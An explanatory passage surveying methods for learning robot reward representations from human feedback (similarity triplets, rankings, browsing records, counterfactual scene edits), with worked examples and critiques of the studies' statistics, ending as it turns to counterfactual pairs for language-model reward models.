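For example, once φ roughly captures height and laptop distance, an algorithm could look for three runs with nearly the same laptop distance but different heights, so the person wouldn't have to weigh one feature against the other. The robot would learn little from the answers about how important height is compared with laptop distance, but it can learn that from preference queries. The answers would help it rule out spurious features. If two of the runs had similar heights but very different elbow positions, and the person called them alike, that would be evidence that elbow position doesn't matter to the person.

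The first difficulty is that the axes of a learned map don't correspond to single features, so runs that match in one of φ's outputs may still differ slightly in several features. The second is that a robot that doesn't yet represent tilt can't hold it constant, so early questions would still be confusing for the features it is missing. A partial remedy is to ask about three runs that φ maps to almost the same point. If a person immediately picks one as different, the robot has probably missed a feature.

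### What has followed since 2023

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of SIRL, or a study in which people answered similarity questions about a robot they already used in daily life. Bobu and colleagues called for such a study, since people who know a robot would have their own sense of what matters. In a later survey, they conclude that representations usually match people's better when people supervise them directly, though this takes more effort, and that they match poorly when there is too little supervision. The survey shares its first and last authors with the SIRL paper, so it is not an independent check.

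Other researchers have used similarity questions mostly to search for varied behaviors. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) wanted to find out what patterns a swarm of simple robots can form. Brown also co-wrote SIRL, but here the two had a person assign each pattern to a class or declare it new, rather than compare triplets. A program then generated triplets by combining two members of one class with a member of another. If someone sorts 30 patterns into three classes of ten, this yields 3 × 45 × 20 = 2,700 triplets, whereas showing 30 patterns three at a time yields ten. Their method discovered 19% more behaviors than hand-made features did for robots with two sensors, and 3% more for robots with one. Classes suit patterns that differ in kind, but they would lose information about a gradual feature such as distance to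 a laptop, because all runs in a class count as equally similar.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) asks people which two of three behaviors are most similar and which two are most different. The two answers rank all three distances, while the answer to SIRL's question identifies only the smallest. For a triplet like the one in the table above, all three people would give the same second answer (B and C are most different). The extra question could therefore make confusing triplets more useful to a robot, if people don't mind answering it.

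*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) found that its search performed better when its learned measure predicted held-out similarity judgments more accurately. A similar check might have shown a designer that 100 answers were too few in JacoRobot. The check would be easy to try for reward learning, although a good score would not show whether the judgments covered the features a later user needs.

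Researchers in reward learning have moved toward information that people provide more readily. Dennler and colleagues object that similarity questions take conscious effort and don't help the user customize the robot, so people may lack the motivation to answer them. Instead of asking people which behaviors are alike, they learn from what people choose to look at while browsing, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) infers similarity from preference labels. Dennler and colleagues did not include SIRL in their experiments, so it is unknown whether browsing or similarity questions give the better representation for the same amount of a person's time.

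Another limitation is the kind of input. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) criticizes earlier work, including SIRL, for relying on hand-chosen features or simple measurements such as positions. Even JacoRobot's 2,037 inputs are exact coordinates and rotations from a simulator. A robot with a camera would first have to find the laptop in the image, and SIRL's experiments do not show that a few hundred similarity answers are enough for that. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* trains its visual representation from preference feedback instead.

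*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) goes back to naming features, but has a language model do most of the naming. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add distance to the laptop as a feature, extend it to other electronics, and remove features that no longer matter. In a study, 12 participants rated this system significantly higher for understanding their intent than one that could only add features and one that could only remove them. The experimenters had again fixed the preferences in advance, and they did not compare the system with SIRL.

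The paper acknowledges that its language model handles widely shared preferences well but fails with personal or counterintuitive ones. Similarity questions might be most useful for these harder cases, because the robot doesn't have to guess what people usually care about and users don't have to put their preferences into words. Testing this would require participants to bring their own preferences, but every study of SIRL so far has supplied the preferences.

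## Similarity inferred from rankings and from browsing

Two methods that came after SIRL get triplets from things people already do while setting up a robot. One uses preference rankings of videos, and the other uses records of which options people tried while customizing a robot. Neither collects direct judgments of whether two behaviors are alike, so each relies on an assumption about what a ranking or a click reveals about similarity.

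### From a ranking to a triplet

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, introduced RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), which works with camera images. (They are a different team from Tien and colleagues, who studied the feeding robot.) A person ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst, and RAPL assumes that the second video is more like the first than the third is. If i, j and k are the best, second and worst videos, then

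P(j is closer to i than k is) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

where d is the distance between two videos in the learned representation. This is the STE formula with d in place of the squared distance.

The assumption is always true if "alike" means "close in reward". With rewards of 10, 7 and 2, the second and third videos are 3 and 8 below the best, and the second video's gap can never be the larger one. The anchor has to be the best or worst video, because the ranking doesn't show which of those two the middle video is closer to. With rewards of 10, 3 and 2, the middle video is much closer to the worst.

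Converting a ranking into a triplet also discards the ranking's direction. "i is closer to j than to k" would be just as true if i were the worst video and k the best. The triplets therefore teach RAPL which videos resemble each other, but it needs an example of good behavior to learn which ones are good.

### Matching a preferred video

RAPL's network turns each frame into 32 numbers in the simulations, so a video becomes a cloud of points. To compare two videos, RAPL uses optimal transport. Imagine a small pile of sand on each point of the first cloud, and look for the cheapest way to move the sand so that it forms the second cloud. Each move costs the amount of sand times the distance it travels, and d is the total cost. (The formula in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, the extended 2024 version of the paper, has a minus sign in front of this total. It looks like a slip, because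 it would make the most different videos count as the most alike.)

Suppose each frame is a single number, a preferred video has frames at 0 and 1, and the robot's video has frames at 0.2 and 1.1. Each frame holds half the sand. The plan with the smallest total of amount times distance moves the sand from 0.2 to 0 and from 1.1 to 1, for a total of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

Each of the robot's frames receives a reward equal to the negative of its share of the cost, which here gives −0.10 and −0.05. A policy trained on this reward learns to reach situations that the network represents much like those in the preferred video. In the simulations, RAPL used ten expert videos and compared each run with the closest one.

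This way of comparing videos ignores the order of the frames. A video played backward produces the same cloud of points, so RAPL could fail to distinguish putting a plate down from picking it up unless their individual frames look different.

### Results with simulated rankings

Tian and colleagues first used a program that ranked videos by a known reward. They tested RAPL on two tasks in a toy world. In the first, an agent had to push objects to a goal while staying out of a forbidden zone. In the second, it had to push the objects to the goal together instead of one at a time. RAPL's policies succeeded about 80% of the time on the first task and 60% on the second, similar to policies trained on the true reward.

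The differences were larger with a simulated Franka robot arm that had to push two objects to a goal together. With 150 rankings, RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, again similar to the success rate with the true reward, while no alternative got much above 10%. One alternative was an ordinary reward network that learned directly from the same rankings. The others used the same transport reward with image representations learned without rankings, so matching an expert video alone was not enough.

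RAPL's success rate fell to about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Doubling the direct reward network's data to 300 rankings improved its policy only slightly.

The comparison with direct reward learning isn't quite even, because RAPL also had the ten expert videos, which the direct network couldn't use. The other alternatives had the expert videos but not the rankings. The results therefore show that RAPL's combination of rankings and expert videos works well, but not how much of its advantage over direct learning comes from the triplets.

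In a harder task, the simulated person wanted the arm to push the rectangular blocks together and leave the cubes alone, regardless of color. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time, while the alternatives succeeded about 10% of the time or less. The table shows the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true reward over the moments in a run, averaged over 100 runs. A correlation of 1 means the two rewards rank the moments identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

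| Task | RAPL | Direct reward learning | Best representation learned without rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping, Franka arm | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Grouping among clutter, Franka arm | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Grouping, Kuka arm | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Direct learning may have done worse because it relied on the wrong parts of the image. In heat maps, the direct network's output depended heavily on the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's depended more on the objects and the goal. A stronger test for spurious features would make color predict the right shape in the training videos and then swap the colors, as in the cube experiments with reasons.

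Two choices made these experiments easier than real use. The policies received the exact positions of the objects instead of images, so only the reward had to be computed from camera input. The team also chose a pool of videos whose true rewards were spread roughly evenly, which a designer can't do without knowing the reward. In a real pool, most runs might be mediocre, and rankings of nearly equal runs would be noisier.

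### Changing the robot's body

The last row of the table tests transfer. The simulated person ranked only videos of the Franka arm, and the team then used the reward to train a Kuka arm, which looks different. RAPL's success rate stayed close to the true reward's, while the alternatives rarely succeeded. For the reward to recognize that the Kuka arm's behavior matches a Franka video, the representation has to give similar numbers to two images in which the objects are in the same places but the arms differ. It must therefore be roughly invariant to the arm's appearance, at least for these two arms.

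In the toy world, RAPL learned to group objects from videos of an agent shaped like a short stick. That agent succeeded about 60% of the time, while an agent shaped like a longer stick, which is better at keeping objects together, succeeded about 80% of the time. A reward for merely imitating the short stick's movements would probably not have allowed this improvement.

All of these tests kept the preference the same and changed only the body, so they don't show whether the representation would help with another person's preference.

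### Twenty rankings on a real robot

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* also tested RAPL on a real Franka arm with human rankings. The person giving the rankings wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and pick up a fork by its handle and set it down gently in a bowl. For each task, the team trained a starting policy on 100 varied demonstrations and collected 20 rankings of its behavior. RAPL learned a reward from those rankings and used it to generate 200 more. The team then adjusted the policy with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred motions more likely without trial and error.

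The main advantage is the time saved, since collecting 200 rankings by hand for one task takes about a day. The table shows the share of 15 test setups in which the person approved of the robot's behavior.

| Task | Starting policy | Direct learning, 20 rankings | Direct learning, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 hand-labeled rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
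| Fork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Fifteen trials per policy are too few to distinguish most of these scores. A score of 0.8 is 12 successes, and 0.7 is 10 or 11. If a policy's real success rate is 0.7, its score has a standard error of about 0.12, and telling 0.7 from 0.8 reliably would take roughly 290 trials per policy. The cup policy clearly improved on its starting point (p ≈ 0.003), but the gains for the fork and the chips could each be due to chance.

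Combining the tasks gives good evidence that RAPL learned more from 20 rankings than direct learning did. RAPL succeeded in about 30 of 45 trials, compared with about 12 for direct learning from 20 rankings and 12 for the starting policies. The policies trained on hand labels also succeeded about 30 times, but these results are consistent with a real difference of up to 20 percentage points in either direction. RAPL's lead over direct learning from 60 rankings, which succeeded 22 or 23 times, could also be due to chance.

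### When equal rewards hide a difference

RAPL treats behaviors as alike when a person values them about equally, even if they look very different. Suppose Ana wants a robot arm to stay high above the table and far from the laptop, and cares about both equally, so her reward is the sum of the two features.

| Run | Height | Distance to the laptop | Ana's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
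| Q | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| S | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Ana ranks the runs P, Q, S, so RAPL treats Q as more similar to P than S is. If asked which run was more like P, she would almost certainly have chosen S, which is just as close to the laptop as P and only slightly lower. Training on her ranking would therefore change the representation in the opposite way from training on her similarity judgment.

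Moving P and Q together helps with Ana's own task. The representation can drop every difference that doesn't affect her reward, including spurious ones, which leaves fewer ways for the learned reward to go wrong. This may be part of why RAPL needs so few rankings.

But suppose Ben uses the robot next and cares only about the laptop, so he strongly prefers Q to P. If a frozen representation had merged the two runs, a reward built on it could not rank Q above P.

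P and Q can stay partly distinct after training on Ana's rankings, because RAPL starts from a network that already distinguishes many kinds of images and, in the simulations, changes only the last layer. But a representation that contained only Ana's reward would fit every ranking she could give, which is the weakness SinglePref had in Bobu and colleagues' simulations.

RAPL's experiments used the same preference for training and testing, so they don't measure how much this matters. A simple way to test it would be to train the representation on one person's rankings and then use it to learn a second person's reward. Collecting rankings from both people should help, since Ben's rankings would push P and Q apart. Tian and colleagues list feedback from several people as future work.

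Another solution is to learn the representation without using preferences, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) do in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. They train a network on all users' recordings, without labels, to predict how a robot's state will change after each action. They then freeze the network, sort users into groups with similar preferences, and train one reward per group. In simulated walking and running tasks with 30 scripted users, three or five groups served users better than one shared reward or 30 separate ones.

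This network isn't trained to merge two behaviors just because one person likes them equally, or to ignore details that nobody cares about. Keeping those details could be a bigger problem with camera images than with the compact robot states in these experiments.

### Triplets from browsing

CLEA (contrastive learning from exploratory actions), the browsing method of Dennler and colleagues, assumes that people browsing a long list of robot behaviors try the ones that seem relevant and skip the rest. It takes two behaviors from one group (tried or skipped) and one from the other, and trains the representation to place the first two closer together. It uses the same loss as SIRL.

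In the first study, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find things in a room. The robot needed signals to show when it was waiting, was searching, had found an item, or needed help fetching it. Each signal combined one of 5,192 videos, shown on the robot's screen, with one of 867 sounds and one of 2,125 head movements. The interface showed up to 100 options at a time.

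Participants tried an average of 73 behaviors on the robot, or about six for each part of each signal. If someone tries six of 100 options, CLEA can form more than 27,000 triplets without asking any questions. But these triplets contain far less information than 27,000 separate answers would, because they all come from the same six choices.

Half of the training triplets treat two skipped options as similar, which is the weakest part of the assumption. A person might skip one sound because it is too loud and another because it is sad, but CLEA would still treat them as alike. People also tried behaviors that had nothing to do with the signal, just to see what the robot could do. CLEA relies on such noise averaging out over many people.

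In the second study, 42 new people each ranked five behaviors at a time, ten times. Dennler and colleagues used 70% of each person's data to train a reward on the frozen representation and tested it on the rest. They compared CLEA with an untrained network, large pretrained video and audio networks, and two kinds of autoencoder. They also combined CLEA with each autoencoder.

CLEA combined with a plain autoencoder predicted about 97% of the held-out choices for videos and 95% for sounds, significantly better than any method without CLEA. For head movements, no differences were significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons, and the untrained network did about as well as CLEA. In a separate comparison, the combined method reached 97% for videos, 94% for sounds and 97% for head movements. A reward network that learned from each person's rankings and the raw data reached 94%,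 90% and 57%. Learning features from other people therefore helped most with head movements, where the reward network overfit each person's own data.

Accuracies near 97% are surprisingly high for predicting human choices. If the team held out individual comparisons rather than whole rankings, many test answers would follow from training answers about the same ranking. That would make the task easier for all the methods without favoring CLEA.

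The team also tested how quickly a simple weighted sum of the features could capture a person's preferences, using five representation sizes for each of the three kinds of behavior. A version of CLEA did best in 13 of the 15 cases. Three of the seven methods used CLEA, so if all seven were equally good, one of those three would have done best in about six cases.

Individual scores in this test are less reliable. For head movements with 64 features, the combination with a plain autoencoder scores 0.207 in one of the paper's tables, but what should be the same method scores 0.396 in another. The gaps between methods are often smaller than this difference.

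Adding an autoencoder didn't always help. Dennler and colleagues explain that gestures of fear and excitement can have very similar joint angles, so an autoencoder places them close together. CLEA is meant to separate them because people respond to them differently.

Unlike the SIRL participants, people in both studies had their own preferences, not ones assigned or explained to them. The second group's results also suggest that the learned representations transfer to new people, although both groups came from the same university. But the team trained separate representations for each signal, so the study doesn't show that features learned from "searching" signals would help someone design a "waiting" signal.

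CLEA is less likely than RAPL to merge behaviors that one person values equally, because it pools the choices of many people with different tastes. It can still lose a feature that didn't affect which behaviors anyone tried. Dennler and colleagues add that people who already know a robot may have little reason to explore, so the method may work best when a robot is new.

### Triplets from the order of frames

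A recording of someone doing a task well can supply triplets without any ranking or browsing, if later frames are closer to the goal than earlier ones. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*. They trained the same image-and-text model with six different losses on 132 expert demonstrations of simulated robot tasks. The triplet version uses the written instruction as the anchor, and training moves a later frame closer to it than an earlier one.

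On three tasks left out of training, the model had to pick which of two moments had the higher true reward. It was right 47% of the time before this training. After training with the simple triplet loss, it was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the next best loss and 52% for the worst.

A second test measured whether the predicted reward rose steadily during expert runs. The triplet loss again had the highest average, but its lead over the next two methods was much smaller than the variation between runs. Every method did badly on the door-opening task, which requires reaching the handle and then moving it. Roy and colleagues trained no policies on these rewards, so a search might still find ways to exploit them.

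These results suggest that most of the improvement will not come from a more complicated loss. But frame order teaches only progress toward the goal. In Tian and colleagues' toy world, a progress-based reward trained on 500 demonstrations gave high scores to videos in which the agent pushed objects toward the goal through the forbidden zone.

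## Asking people which changes to a scene are irrelevant

Rankings, browsing records and similarity judgments show only indirectly what a person ignores, so the robot has to infer it from many answers. A more direct method is to show the person a counterfactual example, in which one thing in the scene has changed, and ask whether the change should matter.

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) uses such questions to repair a robot's policy. In its main example, a factory trains a robot to fetch ceramic and metal mugs, but the buyer's mug is glass, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The buyer can't tell whether the glass, the table or the mug's position caused the crash. Training every robot to ignore a mug's material would not suit everyone, because another buyer might consider the glass one a cup and not want it when asking for a mug.

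### From a failed run to a question

Their method, DFA, has five steps.

1. The robot tries the task, and the person says whether it succeeded.
2. After a failure, the person demonstrates the task once from the same starting point.
3. A program edits the starting scene, runs the robot's policy in each edited version, and looks for the smallest edit under which the robot acts as the person did.
4. The person sees the failed run next to the successful run in the edited scene, and says whether the edited property should matter for the task.
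5. If it shouldn't, the program copies the demonstration with every possible value of that property, keeps the actions the same, and retrains the policy on the copies.

For step 3, the program describes the scene as a list of objects and their properties, such as the mug's material and color. It then solves this problem:

minimize the number of properties changed, subject to |aₜ(edited scene) − aₜ(demonstration)| < ε at every step t

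Here aₜ is the action at step t and ε is a tolerance. Suppose the mug is blue glass, ε is 0.05, and the search produces these invented results.

| Mug in the edited scene | Properties changed | Largest difference from the demonstrated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blue glass (no edit) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Red glass | 1 | 0.58 |
| Blue ceramic | 1 | 0.03 |
| Red ceramic | 2 | 0.02 |

Both ceramic mugs meet the condition, and the search picks the blue one because it differs only in material. If the program looked for the closest match instead, it would pick the red ceramic mug, and the person would have to answer a needless question about color.

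The result shows that the robot's policy can handle ceramic but not glass. Only the person knows whether they want the robot to treat the two alike.

### Twenty training sequences from one demonstration

Suppose the person demonstrates once and says that neither material nor color matters. With five materials and four colors, the program can make 5 × 4 = 20 training sequences, counting the original, all with the same actions. A third irrelevant property with three values would raise the total to 60.

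But suppose the person wanted only blue mugs and mistakenly said that color was irrelevant. Five of the 20 sequences show a blue mug, and the other 15 teach the robot to fetch mugs that the person doesn't want. If the person instead says color is relevant when it isn't, the robot is left with only the five blue sequences, all of which are correct. People who are unsure should say that a change matters, because the robot may need more demonstrations later but won't learn anything false.

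### What people could identify

Peng and colleagues tested DFA in three simulated domains. In the first, an agent moves to a colored goal. In the second, it picks up a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. In the third, VIMA, a robot arm puts an object on a target. Only color varies in the first two domains, usually with four values, while VIMA has 29 shapes and 81 colors.

In a pilot, five people tried to name the properties that mattered in five VIMA tasks each, without seeing counterfactuals. None did better than chance. Two listed too many properties, because they couldn't tell what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few, because they didn't imagine other scenes. When the task was to put an object on the blue pan, for instance, they named the target's color but not its shape, since the target in front of them was already a pan. Listing too many properties would leave the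 robot sensitive to spurious features, and listing too few would make it ignore relevant ones.

In the main study, 20 participants each did 12 tasks, giving 240 responses. The robot failed because an object had changed, a new object had appeared, or for another reason, such as a goal in a different place. Participants identified the cause significantly more often after seeing a counterfactual than after seeing only the failed run (p < .001 in every domain), and the gain was largest in VIMA.

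Part of this gain may come from taking a second look. According to the paper's description of the procedure, each participant answered questions about the failed run, then saw the counterfactual and answered the same questions again. However, the paper calls the study "between-subject", which would mean that different people answered with and without counterfactuals. A control group that watched the failed run twice would show how much a second look helps. The chi-squared test used for significance also assumes that all answers are independent, although each person gave many.

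The gain is probably real but unsurprising. The counterfactual shows the same scene with one thing changed, so people can name the cause largely by spotting the difference between two clips. DFA's search has already found that difference, so the person only needs to say whether it should matter.

When the change did matter, for example when the task was to go to the blue object and the counterfactual showed a red one, participants correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, DFA would have trained the robot to ignore something relevant. With four colors, three quarters of the resulting sequences would be wrong, and with VIMA's 81 colors, 80 out of 81 would be. Participants answered differently when the same kind of change was irrelevant (p < .001). However, the experimenters had assigned the goals, so the wording of the task determined the right answer,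 whereas people at home would have to consult their own preferences.

### Whether the answers improved the robot

The team then retrained policies on varied copies of a demonstration and tested each policy on ten new tasks. They chose what to vary in four ways: at random, from answers without counterfactuals, from answers with counterfactuals, and from perfect knowledge. More accurate answers led to better policies.

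This comparison used only the participants' success rates, not their individual answers. The program varied the correct property as often as participants had identified it in that domain, and varied something at random otherwise. Because every change in the comparison really was irrelevant, it measures the benefit of correctly calling a change irrelevant but not the harm of calling a relevant change irrelevant. A test that mixed relevant and irrelevant changes, with the 21% error rate included, would give a better idea of how the method would work in a home.

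Three other conditions also made the experiments easier than real use. First, a program supplied the demonstrations instead of the participants. People move less consistently, and the search requires the actions to match at every step, so one hesitation could rule out the correct edit. Peng and colleagues mention measures that compare whole trajectories, which might tolerate such differences better. Human demonstrations also take time. *Mulligan* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual demonstration" for a full human demonstration from a start where the policy has just failed, which is DFA's second step. Each one takes as much operator time as any other demonstration, so the operator chooses when to record one instead of doing so after every failure.

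Second, the program had a complete list of the properties that could change. If the true cause is missing from the list, the search may find nothing or find an edit that restores the right actions by coincidence. Third, the search was exhaustive. VIMA scenes have up to four objects, so there are 4 × (28 + 80) = 432 ways to change one shape or color and about 79,000 ways to change two. The team shortened the search by first checking whether an object's presence made any difference. They suggest learning from earlier tasks which edits to try first.

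DFA's answers are also coarse. A person can say that color doesn't matter, but not that blue and green are fine while red isn't.

### From retraining a policy to training a reward

DFA doesn't learn a reward, but a designer can use the same answers to train a reward model. If a person says an edit makes no difference, the original trajectory and its edited copy are equally good, so the designer can label the pair as a tie in the training data.

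Let g be the reward of the original minus the reward of the copy. Bradley-Terry gives the original a probability P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) of being preferred. The usual loss is −y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P), where y is 1 if the person prefers the original and 0 if they prefer the copy. A tie lies halfway between these, so y = ½ and

loss = −½ log P − ½ log(1 − P)

The slope of this loss is P − ½. It is negative when the copy has the higher reward, positive when the original does, and zero only when g = 0. Training therefore moves the two rewards closer together.

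| Gap between the rewards | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.813 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 1.127 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 2.018 | 0.482 |

The lowest possible loss is log 2, or 0.693, so a loss of 0.693 on ties means a perfect fit.

In the laptop example, the mug passes at x = 0.2 and the laptop stands at x = 1. Sliding the whole table 2 to the right puts the mug's path at 2.2 and the laptop at 3. If the person says this makes no difference, the distance reward fits that answer perfectly, because the distance is 0.8 both times. "Stay left" gives the two versions −0.2 and −2.2, a gap of 2, and has a loss of 1.127. This single tie therefore favors the correct reward, while comparisons between paths to the left of the laptop in the first scene could never have separated the two.

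Ties alone can't train a reward, because a reward that gives every trajectory the same score satisfies all of them. The robot still needs preference queries, and it can get some from the same edits by asking which version is better when a person says that a change matters.

Mistaken ties do limited damage if several people answer. Suppose that 79% of answers about a relevant change say the original is better and 21% wrongly call it a tie. The average label is 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.895. The loss is lowest when P equals that average, which happens at a reward gap of about 2.1, so the reward would still clearly favor the original. If only one person answers and wrongly calls it a tie, no other answers outweigh the mistake.

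### Two meanings of "it doesn't matter"

A person who says that a change doesn't matter could mean that the robot should move in the same way, or that the result is just as good. One can be true without the other, as the following changes to the coffee task show.

| Change | Should the robot move differently? | Is the result as good as before? |
|---|---|---|
| The mug is red instead of blue | No | Yes |
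| The mug starts 10 centimeters farther left | Yes | Yes |
| Someone puts the laptop under the mug's path, and the robot doesn't adjust | Yes | No |
| The coffee is cold | No | No |

DFA reuses the demonstrated actions, so it only suits changes with a "no" in the middle column, while a tie label requires a "yes" in the last one. If the mug starts farther left, the old actions would miss it, but a successful delivery is worth the same as before, so the tie is correct. If the coffee is cold, the robot should carry it in the same way, but the person is less happy with it, so a tie would be false. In that case the designer can copy preferences instead of using ties. If the person prefers path A to path B with hot coffee, the program adds the same preference for cold coffee. This trains the reward to keep its ranking of the paths without requiring it to value hot and cold coffee equally.

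As of October 2026, no published robot experiment appears to have trained a reward on ties between original and edited scenes, though researchers have used edited pairs of texts to train language-model rewards. The closest evidence comes from the cube experiments in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. One version of the method penalizes the squared difference between the parts of two runs' rewards that the stated reason doesn't cover, which amounts to declaring the runs tied on everything except size.

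When object sizes and colors were given as numbers, removing the penalty lowered average accuracy on swapped colors from 87% to 73% after training on two tasks, and from 88% to 75% after training on four. Even with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on the picking task was 78%, compared with 54% for a standard reward model.

Requiring equal remainders worked less well when the compared runs differed in many ways. In two pushing tasks where background color was the spurious feature, this version ranked 71% and 76% of pairs correctly after the colors swapped. A looser version, which only encouraged the stated reason to account for more of the difference than the remainder, reached 79% and 90%. These results favor using edited copies, which differ from the original only in the edited property and so should have equal remainders.

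### Marking what matters

People can also mark the relevant parts of an image and let a program alter everything else. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called EXPAND that does this. A person watches a recording of the agent, marks actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around whatever matters for the decision, such as a stop sign when a car should brake. An object detector suggests boxes and tracks them from frame to frame, so people mostly have to remove the wrong ones.

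For each frame, the program makes five copies with different amounts of blur outside the boxes. (The printed formula blurs the boxes instead, but the text and the sample image show the reverse.) The agent chooses actions by their Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after each action. Training penalizes the average difference between the Q-values for the original frame and the blurred copies. For example, if the values of "left" and "right" are 2.0 and 1.5 before blurring and 1.4 and 1.7 after, the differences are 0.6 and 0.2, and the penalty for that copy is 0.4. The good and bad marks also apply to the blurred copies.

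The main experiments used a simple taxi game and four Atari games, with programs in place of human trainers. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND learned to play nearly perfectly with about 35% less experience than methods that used only the good and bad marks. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than those methods. Blurring the whole image or cropping it at random didn't help and sometimes made the agent worse, so the benefit came from knowing which parts of the image to leave sharp.

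Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND with human trainers only in Enduro, a driving game, and the trainers were three graduate students. When they drew boxes, they gave an average of 2,026 marks in 30 minutes, about 16% fewer than the 2,405 they gave without boxes. The agents trained with boxes still learned significantly better. The study is too small to show how ordinary users would do, and graduate students may have a better idea than most people of what a learning program needs.

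By default, EXPAND treats anything outside the boxes as irrelevant, so if a person forgets to mark a pedestrian, training teaches the agent to ignore pedestrians. DFA treats every property as relevant until someone says otherwise, so forgetting to rule one out only means that more demonstrations are needed. DFA's default seems safer, because three of the five people in its pilot left out properties that mattered. Boxes also can't separate the properties of one object. A box around the mug preserves its color as well as its position, so EXPAND can't teach the agent that only the position matters.

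### Editing real scenes

In 2023, DFA depended on simulators whose scenes a program could edit. Image and video models can now edit photographs of real scenes. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, used an image model to change the lighting, background, table height or objects in a robot's camera images. They then used the robot's own network to measure how unusual the edited images were, and predicted from this how often the robot would fail. Over twelve changes and more than 500 real trials, their predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another.

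Such predictions are useful because people are bad at guessing what will break a policy. Changing the table's height by a few centimeters cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. The robot has to reach to a different place when the table's height changes, though few users would say that the height should matter. Copying old actions into edited images would therefore not repair the policy. Majumdar and colleagues instead collected about 100 new demonstrations for each of the three changes predicted to hurt performance most, and success under those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

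The edits have flaws that would matter when users see them. Changing the lighting doesn't move the shadows, an added object can look different from each camera, and no edit can show a change in weight.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) comes closer to what DFA needs, because it produces a video of the policy acting in the edited scene. An image model edits the overhead view, and a video model fills in the other three camera views and then generates all four as the robot moves. For one policy, the predicted success rates under four kinds of change were too low overall, but they correlated with the real rates at 0.86. In one edited scene, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar banana. A user could easily say what was wrong with that clip. Trying every edit would be impractical, because at eight seconds per run, the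 79,000 two-property edits in a VIMA scene would take about 175 hours of generated video.

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) describes an efficient way to narrow down which irrelevant objects to remove from a robot's view. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, lists the parts of the scene that don't matter for the task. The program blurs each listed object and measures how much the robot's planned movement changes. If the change exceeds 2 millimeters, the program removes the object from the camera image before the robot acts. In scenes with distracting objects and backgrounds, this raised success rates by 20 to 40 percentage points. It also worked better than removing everything on the list, probably because each edit can leave marks in the image that disrupt the robot's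 actions.

None of these three systems asks the user anything. The designers or a general-purpose model decide what is irrelevant, as they also do in *RoCoDA* (2024) and *RoboCurate* (2026), which use edited scenes as extra training data. They can reasonably decide this for a stray orange on the counter, but they can't determine whether this buyer thinks of a glass mug as a mug. The blur test could help by limiting the questions to properties that affect the policy. A reward learner could do the same by measuring how much each edit changes the learned reward and asking about the edits that change it most.

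Other recent work on robots uses counterfactuals differently. *CAST* (2025) keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction, so that the robot's actions should change too. A model generated 500,000 such instructions and actions from 60,000 recordings. *CRED* (2026) varies the reward. It computes what the robot would do under each of several candidate rewards and builds preference queries from the resulting trajectories.

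*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) identifies features that the first demonstrations left unclear and requests new demonstrations about them. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant, such as an apple or a fork near the robot's path. The method assumes that people asked for a demonstration about an irrelevant feature would repeat what they did before, so it treats an unchanged demonstration as evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

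*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a user study in which some participants read an explanation that named the unclear feature before they answered ten preference queries. The team showed the robot's behavior in simulation because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe. A safety filter would have prevented accidents, but people would then have seen only acceptable behavior, and rewards fitted to such data tend to overvalue behavior that people reject. Edited scenes, like simulation, let people judge bad outcomes safely, such as a mug falling onto a laptop.

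## Counterfactual pairs for language-model reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If the preferred answers in the reward model's training data tend to be longer, better formatted or more flattering, the reward model may learn to score those properties instead of quality.

Programs can edit text easily, so researchers can make far more counterfactual examples for language models than for robots. The score of an answer should change when an edit affects its quality, such as by adding a factual error, but not when the edit changes only its form, such as by turning a bulleted list into sentences.

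### Small edits that change the ranking

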